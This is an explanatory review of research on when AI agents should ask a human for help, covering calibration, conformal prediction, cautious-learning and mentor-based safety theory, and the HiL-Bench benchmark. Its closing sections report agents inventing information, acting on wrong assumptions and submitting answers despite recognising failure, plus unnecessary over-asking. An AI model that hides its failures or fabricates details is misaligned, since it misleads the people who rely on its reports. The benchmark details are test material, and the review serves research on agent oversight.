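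*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that evidence-fetching tools, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident because the results are noisy. The purchasing agent might find three pages praising a supplier and become more confident in that supplier, even though the supplier wrote all three.

An agent also can't work out how confident to be in a whole task from its confidence in each step alone, because the answer depends on whether errors tend to occur together. Suppose a purchase takes ten steps and the agent gets each right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes about 60% of purchases without a mistake. If they all fall in the same 5% of purchases, it completes 95%, and if no two fall in the same purchase, it completes only 50%. Lin and colleagues make this point formally and find that errors within a run are correlated.

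Some researchers therefore calibrate against the outcome of the whole task. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, collect confidence signals throughout the agent's run and train a simple model to combine them into one estimate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead trains the agent, rewarding it at each step for stating a confidence close to the eventual result. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, this cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Such an agent might learn that prepayments often go wrong without being able to tell when a particular prepayment is about to.

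### Token probabilities and repeated attempts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the service running the model reveals these probabilities, software can multiply those of the tokens in an answer to get the probability of the whole answer. It can also compute the entropy at each token, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Both calculations need only one run of the model.

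The product of the token probabilities depends heavily on the answer's length. An answer of three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each scores 0.73, while one of twenty such tokens scores 0.12, even if both recommend the same thing. The model also divides its probability between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "pay the deposit" and "release the advance", so a low score may only show that there are many ways to phrase the answer.

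Running the model several times avoids both problems. If eight of ten runs result in a decision to pay the supplier, the agent can treat 0.8 as its confidence in paying. For longer answers, software first groups those that mean the same and then computes the entropy over the groups. Each sample requires another run of the model. The method is also harder to apply to actions than to sentences because, as Lin and colleagues point out, two differently written database queries may return the same result, and two identical tool calls may do different things if something has changed in between.

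A model can also give the same wrong answer across repeated runs. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) ran a model 20 times on each case, with different examples in its prompt, and scored each option by the share of runs in which the model chose it. In some cases the model never chose the correct option, so that option scored zero.

### Conformal prediction

KnowNo, Ren and colleagues' method, doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that checks the model's scores on cases with known answers, then sets a threshold that enough of the correct answers would have passed.

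Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes four things the robot could do, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick a letter. Because each answer is a single token, its probability can serve as a score that isn't affected by the length or wording of the option.

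To set the threshold, the researchers collect calibration cases and label the right option in each. For every case they compute

κ = 1 − the score that the model gave to the right option,

so κ is large when the model thought the right option unlikely. They then sort the values of κ from smallest to largest. With N calibration cases and an acceptable error rate of ε, the threshold q is the value in position

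⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 400 cases and a 15% error rate, this is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so q is the 341st smallest value.

In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. Suppose q is 0.80, so an option must score at least 0.20 to be kept. If the plastic bowl scores 0.45 and the metal one 0.40, both remain and the robot asks which to use. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, it heats the plastic bowl without asking.

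The calculation works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than the 341st smallest calibration value is therefore at least 341/401, or 85.04%. Using the 340th value would guarantee only 84.8%, which is why the formula rounds up. Whenever κ is within the threshold, the right option is among those the robot keeps. The robot then either carries it out or offers it to a person, who is assumed to choose correctly.

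The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. With 400 cases, about one set in a hundred would give less than 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore set a somewhat stricter threshold, so that the target holds with 99% probability for the set they have. For tasks with several steps, they score each calibration run by its least confident correct step, so that one threshold covers the whole run.

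A model with poor scores can still meet the target, but it will ask for help more often. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, the method chose a correct plan about 87% of the time, both with Google's PaLM-2L on a real robot and with GPT-3.5 without the robot. It asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. When a real robot arm sorted toy food with a target of 75%, it completed 74% of trials with help and 38% without, but it asked at least once in 92% of trials.

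KnowNo also aims to limit the error rate, which is different from weighing the value of information. It asks whenever two options pass, even if the choice between them hardly matters, and it counts a misplaced toy as just as much of a failure as a melted bowl. Its guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out what it chooses. A follow-up, *LBAP* (2024), adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible, to bring the planner's confidence closer to its actual success rate.

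### Cases unlike the old ones

The argument about ranks fails if the new case comes from a different distribution than the calibration cases. Suppose the purchasing agent's 400 calibration cases are all orders from suppliers that send an invoice after delivery. Paying was nearly always right, and the threshold is again 0.80. Now a supplier asks for payment in advance, and the model gives "pay" a score of 0.97 and "have finance check the company first" a score of 0.02. If the check is the right option, its κ is 0.98, well above the threshold. Only "pay" is within the threshold, so the agent pays without asking. It could make the same mistake with every prepayment, and the 85% guarantee would not apply to any of them.

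Adding some prepayments to the calibration set would only partly fix this. If they make up 2% of orders, the agent can get all of them wrong and still be right in 85% of orders overall. The developer could compute a separate threshold for prepayments, but the formula needs at least six labelled examples to give a usable threshold for a 15% target error rate, and at least 99 for a 1% rate. In a novel situation, she may not have any labelled examples.

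An agent's own actions can also undermine the guarantee. Lin and colleagues note that the agent's decisions at each step change which situations it meets later. Statisticians have extended conformal prediction to some kinds of gradual or limited change, but the standard methods do not directly cover runs in which every step depends on the whole history.

A more direct approach is to measure how unfamiliar a case is. Using the same lists of numbers as retrieval, software can find the distance from the present order to the nearest past one and have the agent ask if it is too large. However, this distance may not reflect the differences that matter. An order for a familiar antibody from an unfamiliar company may look almost identical to a hundred earlier antibody orders, since only the payment terms differ, while an ordinary order written in French may look very unfamiliar. The agent would then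 ask about the French order and pay the unfamiliar company without asking.

An agent does worse still if it uses the nearest case without checking how near it is. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) give the example of a program that has seen only handwritten digits and is then given a picture of a boot. Some digit will always be the closest match, and a program that copies what worked for that digit will label the boot as that digit with no sign of doubt.

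### Disagreement about rewards

Mohammedalamen and colleagues wanted an agent to learn caution in such cases without being told which actions were safe. In their basic task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 point for naming it correctly and nothing for a mistake. Asking for help always earns 0.25 points. During training the agent sees only digits, so asking is rarely worthwhile. The researchers then show it letters and pictures of clothing. An agent that used a single neural network to predict the reward of each action asked for help with less than 2% of the clothing pictures.

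The researchers instead trained 2,000 such networks, each with different starting values and a different order of examples. The networks make similar predictions for digits, because the training data determine what each action earns. They also all predict that asking earns 0.25, because it always did in training. But the data don't determine what naming a digit would earn when the image is a boot, so the networks' predictions for that differ.

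Their method, k-of-N, uses this disagreement to make the agent cautious. In each round it draws N of the networks at random, works out how well the agent's current policy would do according to each, and adjusts the policy to do better under the k networks that give it the worst results. The agent maximises its average reward when k equals N, and prepares for nearly the worst case when k is 1 and N is large.

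As a simplified example, suppose three networks predict that answering "3" to the boot would earn 0.9, 0.1 and 0. An agent that goes by the average, 0.33, answers "3", while one that goes by the lowest prediction expects 0 and asks for help.

With k at 1, N at 20 and a separate policy worked out for each picture, the agent asked for help with 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters, but only 2% of new digits. When one policy had to serve all the clothing pictures, it asked about 29% of them. The letters it did not ask about, such as o, s and l, tended to resemble digits, so the networks presumably agreed about them.

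In a harder version of the task, help is sometimes unavailable. Correctly naming the digit d now earns d + 1 points, and wrongly naming it loses (d + 2)/9. A blind guess loses 0.1 points on average whichever digit the agent names, but a wrong "9" loses 1.22 and a wrong "0" only 0.22. Part of the input indicates whether help is available. If it is, asking earns 0.05, which is better than any mistake but worse than any correct answer. If not, asking loses 1.22.

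On the clothing pictures, the cautious agents asked much more often than the others when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and favoured low digits, which limited their losses, though no one had told them that low digits were safer. A purchasing agent with the same ability would write to the manager if she was at work, and might order the smallest pack from a familiar supplier if she was away.

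The method needs enough experience to learn what is safe. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, the agents did not become more cautious, apparently because the networks had not learned that asking gave a steady reward. The tasks were also tiny, and the method had to calculate exactly how well each policy would do, which is far from possible for an agent that can write any email or call any tool.

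### A running estimate of success

An agent can also become less certain while it works. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, describes a small language model that estimates throughout its answer whether it will succeed and can hand the task to a larger model. No person is involved, but an agent could in principle use the same estimates to decide when to ask someone.

The estimate starts from the share of similar tasks that the small model usually gets right. After each token, software looks at a signal such as entropy and compares how common that reading is in successful and failed answers. It then updates the log-odds of success:

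new log-odds = old log-odds + log(probability of the signal in successes / probability of the signal in failures).

If the model succeeds 60% of the time, its odds of success start at 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in failures halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, a 43% chance of success. A second such signal lowers the chance to 27%. High entropy doesn't always mean failure, so the software estimates how common each signal is from past answers whose correctness is known.

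Write B for the current estimate, q for the larger model's chance of success, G for the cost of handing over, L for the cost of a wrong answer, and R for the cost of finishing the answer. Handing over costs G + (1 − q) × L on average, and finishing costs R + (1 − B) × L. The agent should therefore hand over when

B < q − G/L + R/L.

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, G is 0.15, L is 1, and each of the 40 tokens costs 0.002. The threshold starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.75 at the last token. The small model begins with a 60% chance of success, which is below the threshold, so the rule often hands tasks over before there is any evidence about them.

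The rule leaves out a third choice, which is to continue for one more token and then decide. Finding the best moment to stop is an optimal-stopping problem, which can be solved backwards by working out the best choice at the last token, then at the one before, and so on. Shaikh proves that the best policy has a single threshold at each token, assuming that the signals are independent of one another given whether the answer will succeed. This is because the expected loss from handing over is the same whatever the estimated chance of success, while the expected loss from continuing falls as that estimate rises.

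In the simulation, the penalty for waiting was so small that the best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, where it jumped to 0.75. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right. The simpler rule handed over 68% and got 93.4% right, with a higher penalty. For the purchasing agent, this suggests doing the easy checks first and deciding whether to ask just before the payment. But if the manager takes a day to reply, waiting to ask causes a delay that the simulation leaves out, so the agent should ask sooner.

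Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks, with a model that solved 62.3% of them and a larger one that solved 80.9%. The agent handed the task to the larger model when its estimate fell below 0.5, which happened in 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Together the models solved 74.7% while generating about as many tokens as the small model alone. The token count overstates the saving, since each token from the larger model takes more compute to produce. The test was a single run, and it used a fixed threshold, so it didn't test the optimal-stopping policy.

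The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong, so handing them over would not have fixed nearly half of the failures. Lin and colleagues recommend judging a signal by whether stepping in would change the outcome, as well as by how well it predicts failure. The difference matters even more when the agent could ask a person. A low chance of success may mean that the task is hard for everyone, while an agent that is sure it can complete a payment may still need a person's permission to make it, which a larger model could not grant.

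### Confident errors

Shaikh's simulation also included failures that gave the same signals as successes, so no threshold could separate the two. When these made up 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent handed over 37% of the time instead of 47%, although it needed help just as much.

An agent that sees no gap in its information gets no warning from any of the signals described here. Zhao and colleagues hid flight reservations from their agents, so that a search returned one booking and gave no hint of another. The agent would probably state high confidence and give "cancel this booking" a high probability, and repeated runs would choose the same booking. If reward models receive only the search result, nothing in it would make their scores differ, and the case looks like many ordinary cancellations. Conformal prediction would leave only that one option, so the agent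 would go ahead. A stored answer can also hide a gap if it seems to settle a question that it doesn't.

Agreement among different companies' models is not a reliable sign that they are right. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before an attempt, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The instruction to look for bugs reduced agreement to 44% of tasks and raised the share of correct shared predictions to 38%, so most were still wrong. For an action as costly as a first prepayment, the laboratory can instead require the agent to ask for guidance no matter how confident it is.

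## What can be proved about an agent that may ask a mentor

If the purchasing agent must ask the manager before every unfamiliar payment, it is useful only as long as she is willing to keep answering. Ideally it would learn from her answers and ask less often over time. Learning theorists have studied whether an agent can do this and still avoid disaster in new situations. They call the person the agent asks a "mentor", and they look for guarantees that hold even in the worst case their assumptions allow.

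No guarantee is possible without some assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying things has to guess, and it can't take back a wrong guess. Most theory of trial-and-error learning avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake. Asking a mentor is another way to avoid it, because she can tell the agent what to do before anyone tries the wrong action.

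### An accurate answer or none

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) define a strict version of the task. A learner receives cases one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each case, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the right one or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then sees the right answer. A single answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure. The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the learner may say "I don't know" at most B(ε, δ) times. This limit doesn't depend on the number of cases, so the share the learner asks about approaches zero as the run gets longer.

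One example is a bar with a group of regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the names of those present whether there will be a fight. With ten customers there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit everything it has seen. If they all lead to the same prediction, it gives that prediction. Otherwise it says "I don't know", sees whether there is a fight, and crosses off the pairs that predicted wrongly.

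Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy are in the bar and a fight breaks out. The instigator must be one of these three and the peacemaker one of the seven who are absent, which leaves 21 of the 90 possible pairs. If only Dee and Ed come the next night, the learner can predict a quiet evening, although it has never seen that group. If Dee joins Ann, Bob and Cy, it has to say "I don't know", because she may be the peacemaker. The outcome it sees after each "I don't know" rules out at least one pair, so it can say this at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group might say it 1,024 times.

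However, an agent may have to ask a great many questions if it must never make a mistake. Suppose the manager approves a prepayment only if certain conditions all hold, and the agent has to work out which of n possible conditions she cares about. An agent that refuses whenever it is unsure can learn her rule with at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that an agent that must never be wrong could need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2), which is about a million when n is 40.

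Later work allows some mistakes and studies the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), an adversary mixes corrupted cases in with ordinary ones, and the learner may abstain. If it doesn't know how ordinary cases are distributed, then for any α between 0 and 1 it must, in the worst case, make on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) needless abstentions over T cases. For 10,000 cases and α = 0.5, that is about 100 of one or the other, ignoring constant factors. A learner that knows the distribution can do much better. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), such a learner needlessly abstains at most twice on average, and its mistakes grow only with the logarithm of T.

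### Multiplying the chances of safety

These results count every mistake equally, but some mistakes are far more likely than others to do irreparable harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call any irreparable harm a catastrophe. They score each step by μ, the probability that the agent's action avoids one, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then the product

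μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, over T steps.

An agent that runs a 0.1% risk at every step has only about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting through 1,000 steps, even though its average score is a nearly perfect 0.999. To have a 95% chance, it would have to cut the risk per step to about 1 in 20,000.

At each step the agent sees the situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the action she would take. It never observes μ, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps that involve a question to approach zero as the planned number of steps, T, grows. The agent knows T in advance, so it can be more careful on a longer job.

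To act without asking, the agent has to carry an answer over from one situation to another. The assumption that allows this is called local generalisation:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × the distance between x and x′,

where m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and L is a constant. The left side is the difference in safety between doing what she would do in x and doing what she would do in x′ instead. If L is 0.2 and two orders are 0.05 apart, using the answer for one on the other adds at most one percentage point of risk.

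### When the agent can ask less

Local generalisation is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some environments the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

One such environment places all situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The safe action can be chosen independently for each section, as if by tossing a coin, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the next. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle, with the risk rising as steeply as L allows.

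Suppose there are 1,000,000 steps and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, so the agent has to guess there, and about half of its guesses will be wrong. Each of these roughly 450,000 wrong actions adds at most 0.005% risk, and 0.0025% on average, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

A policy set by a separate coin toss for each section has no pattern to learn. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which policies in the class can produce every combination of yes and no. "Prepay anything up to some limit" has a VC dimension of 1, because no limit would allow $900 and forbid $300. The coin-toss class has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows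 without end. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both go to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't bunch too tightly in one region. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, their theorem instead requires the stricter condition of a finite Littlestone dimension. Spending limits don't meet this condition, because the adversary can keep choosing amounts close to where the limit might be.

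The algorithm behind this result gives each candidate policy a weight. At random moments the agent asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that would have chosen a different action. At other times it draws a policy according to the weights. Before taking the action that policy would choose, it finds the recorded case most similar to the current situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that case is too different, the agent asks the mentor and records her answer. The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity check limits how much risk each mistake can add.

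This check is stricter than one that only measures how unfamiliar a case is, because it looks for the same action in the agent's record. If the agent proposes to pay in advance and its record contains no case in which the manager chose to do that, it asks. A check based only on unfamiliarity could allow the prepayment because the order resembled earlier ones.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve very little. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore adds rewards, in an environment where each action affects what happens next and some actions can't be undone. Regret is the difference between the mentor's and the agent's total rewards when they start from the same place and act separately. If the mentor takes the good path at the first step and the agent takes the bad one, the agent's regret grows at every later step.

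*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already proved a regret bound for an agent with an adviser, but only for finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. There, an agent can eventually ask about every state. A purchasing agent may never see exactly the same order twice, so Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and rely on local generalisation instead.

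They show that the reward the agent loses is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem, where regret is now the sum of the differences in safety at each step. Since that regret goes to zero, so does the average loss of reward per step. The argument works because the agent never uses μ, so the guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies the similarity assumption, including ones that describe how likely the agent's actions are to lead to particular states.

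The rate at which an agent asks questions can fall very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the upper limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, an agent that takes a million steps might ask on about 3% of them when n is 1, but on 53% when n is 10. With n at 10, the rate would not fall to 10% until the agent had taken 10²² steps. These are upper limits, and an agent in a more predictable environment might ask much less. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could lower the limits considerably, since the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

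### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no measure of similarity. The agent considers many models of how the world works and updates the probability of each from experience. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across these models, much as the cautious digit-naming agent did with its networks. It lets the mentor take a step if every plan's worst-case result is zero, or if a randomly drawn model of the world and a randomly drawn model of the mentor suggest that she would do clearly better.

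Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor from whatever position it is in, and that its probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. Their proof uses a copy of the true model of the world, changed so that all rewards are zero forever once the event happens. Until the event happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can rule out the copy. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the copy in its set of models, and any action that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The purchasing agent would therefore leave the laboratory's first prepayment to the manager, even though nobody had told it that prepayments were risky.

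Once she has made one, prepaying is no longer unprecedented, and the guarantee does not stop the agent from making the next prepayment to a fraudster. A narrower event, such as prepaying an unregistered company, may still be covered, but the agent may need to be more pessimistic. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the probability the agent first gave to the true model, and c × w is the probability it first gave to the altered one. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, keeping the chance of failure below 5% takes a β above 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor lead for a while at the start could make w much larger.

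Their agent is an idealisation that nobody could run with a rich set of models, and the proofs don't show how soon it would match the mentor or stop asking. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design and prove a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes that trying anything new could lose it far more than it could gain. It gives control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times so that it can learn from her.

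In the theorem, the chance of starting one of these random stretches at step t is t^(−1/3), and the stretches get longer over time. If the agent values each reward 1% less for every step of delay, then around the millionth step it has a 1% chance per step of starting a stretch, and each stretch lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time. Her share eventually falls to zero, but far too slowly to be of practical help to a lab manager.

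### A mentor who is right and available

The safety guarantees are only as good as the mentor. If the manager runs a 0.1% risk with each decision, an agent that matches her perfectly has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions safely. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the mentor needs to know only one safe action in each situation and needn't recognise every dangerous one. This makes the assumption easier to meet, since a manager who always insists on an invoice can avoid frauds she has never heard of.

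Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and would answer the same question the same way next year. If her answers vary, the agent has to ask repeatedly. For the simplest case, estimating a biased coin's probability of heads, Li and colleagues give a limit of (1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ) flips, where ε is the allowed error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. By this formula, an agent could need 185 questions to learn how often the manager would approve one kind of order, to within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence.

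The mentor may also be unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. When it abstains, it always earns 0 and learns nothing. When it acts, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows one kind of case in which acting is worthwhile, and rewards change gradually as cases become less like it. If the agent always acts on its first case, however strange, its expected loss can be infinite. If every case is extremely strange, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret goes to zero, because acting risks a very large loss and abstaining may give up a reward every time.

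Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only on cases close enough to the familiar one and stops acting where the results show harm. Its average regret goes to zero if the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution, although it again does so slowly when each case takes many numbers to describe. The algorithm requires a safe way to do nothing. The purchasing agent can usually leave an order unsent until the manager returns, but an agent that monitors the laboratory's freezers can't ignore an alarm overnight.

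### Similar cases and simple rules

Local generalisation fails if a small difference between cases has a large effect on safety. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the two spots should get different treatment despite their similar size. They reply that a better description would place such cases far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description. But something still has to compute those distances correctly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has built.

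The agent also has to know in advance what class of rules the mentor's policy belongs to. It could plausibly know this for a spending limit, but nobody can write down the class of rules that covers what a manager finds acceptable. Even a known class can be too large to search. The 2024 algorithm's list of candidate policies can have up to (41/ε)^d entries, where d is the VC dimension and ε shrinks as the job gets longer. For a job of 1,000 steps, with situations described by a single number and d equal to 5, ε is 0.01 and the list could contain about 10¹⁸ policies. Plaut and colleagues say that their later algorithm isn't ready for practical use either.

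A laboratory can come closer to meeting these assumptions by limiting what the agent decides. It could let the agent prepay based on the amount and three yes-or-no checks: whether the company is registered, whether the bank account matches the register, and whether another deposit is outstanding. The distance between two orders with the same three results is then the difference in their amounts, and the manager's policy may be as simple as a spending limit for each of the eight combinations. The agent could learn these limits from a modest number of answers, provided the checks capture what matters to the manager and the agent sends her every order that the checks don't fit.

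## How well current models judge when to ask, and whether training helps

The algorithms that Plaut and colleagues analysed ask the mentor whenever the record holds no similar case with the same action. Most agents in use today have no such rule. Whether they ask depends on tendencies their models learned in training, and on the software and instructions around the model. One way to assess these tendencies is to plant gaps in the work an agent is given and count how many it asks about.

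Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models, released a test of this kind, HiL-Bench, in April 2026. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) describe it in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* In half of its 300 tasks, the agent must change real software, and in the other half it must turn a question into a database query. The researchers took the tasks from two existing tests, SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD. Human experts then removed or altered details until each task contained three to five gaps, 1,131 in all.

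### Gaps that appear during the work

In 42% of the gaps, a necessary detail is missing. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which different users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a question about schools in northern California names schools in the south.

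Every gap in HiL-Bench has one exact answer that the agent cannot guess or find in its files. The experts ruled out details with a customary value, such as retrying a failed connection three times, because an experienced programmer could guess them. They also made sure that the answer to one gap would not reveal the answer to another. Because each gap must have one exact answer, the benchmark excludes many judgements about what is acceptable and mainly tests whether agents ask for missing facts and preferences.

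Most of the gaps appear only once the agent starts work. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. It still caught more of the contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. A researcher's order for an antibody, by contrast, can look complete until the purchasing agent reaches the supplier's payment page.

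The agent asks by calling a tool named ask_human, but a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, handles the question instead of a person. The model compares the question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". If a question covers two gaps, the tool answers only one, and it doesn't answer questions that are too broad. According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable collaborator is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve from its surroundings.

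### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench scores the questions on two measures:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the tasks.

Silent guessing lowers recall and over-asking lowers precision. The main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which only those four are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision 8%, so its Ask-F1 is

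2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%.

An ordinary average would have given it 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with six questions, its precision would have been 67% and its Ask-F1 73%.

Ask-F1 does not account for what a question costs or what its answer is worth. GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the models tested, resolved only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks, but it asked so few questions that it scored 22.3%, more than the agent with 50 questions. If each question costs the lab manager $15, the 50 questions cost $750 and the order of the scores may be right. That order would be wrong for a large project where a question takes someone a few seconds and a missed gap ruins a week's work. A developer would need to know the cost of a question and the value of an answer before choosing an agent by this score.

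### What the models did

The researchers ran four models with all the answers supplied in advance, and again with those answers withheld and ask_human available. A task counted as solved if at least one of a model's three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
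| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

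(The paper's running text gives slightly different figures in places, including best results of 38% on database tasks and 12% on coding.)

The share of tasks solved falls by more than the share of questions the models fail to ask, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. Suppose an agent resolves each gap with a probability of 0.612, Claude's recall on database tasks, and each gap is independent of the others. The agent has a 14% chance of resolving all four gaps in one attempt, and a 36% chance of doing so in at least one of three attempts, which is close to the 39.3% Claude achieved.

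All four models had lower recall on coding than Claude and Gemini had on database work. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the models' wide knowledge of ordinary programming practice, which lets them guess plausibly at almost any missing detail. General knowledge is less useful for guessing how a company defines a "quick" pit stop in a database question.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked questions. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one per database task. A typical task had four gaps and each question resolves at most one, so even a well-chosen question could not have been enough to complete it. The GPT models also tended to make a wrong assumption early and act on it. According to the documentation for one task, a column called economic_resilience did not exist in the live database, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions".

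Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, more than any other model, but nearly two-thirds were irrelevant, often because they were too broad. Claude explored much longer than the others before acting, using two to five times as many tokens on the database tasks. On coding tasks, Claude asked 4.7 questions on average and resolved about 1.2 of 3.6 gaps.

The researchers also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. In one class of failures, the agent pursued the wrong goal or invented information. They report that in 45% of Claude's failures of this kind, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That was nine of 20 database runs, in which Claude had no way to ask for guidance. When it could ask, it did the same in eight of 20 (40%). The other models, when they could ask, submitted answers despite clear evidence of failure in 29 to 35% of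 such cases, so the model families differed less on this point than the 45% suggests.

### How far the results reach

The researchers' task selection guaranteed much of the drop. They kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, and if at least one model usually solved it with every answer supplied. The results therefore show how agents behave when they cannot succeed without asking, but not how often this happens in real work.

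Every task also contains at least three gaps, so none tests whether an agent would ask nothing when it already has everything it needs. Irrelevant questions do lower an agent's precision. But a test with no gaps matters because making an agent ask more can also make it hesitate unnecessarily, as Zhao and colleagues found with most of the older models they tested.

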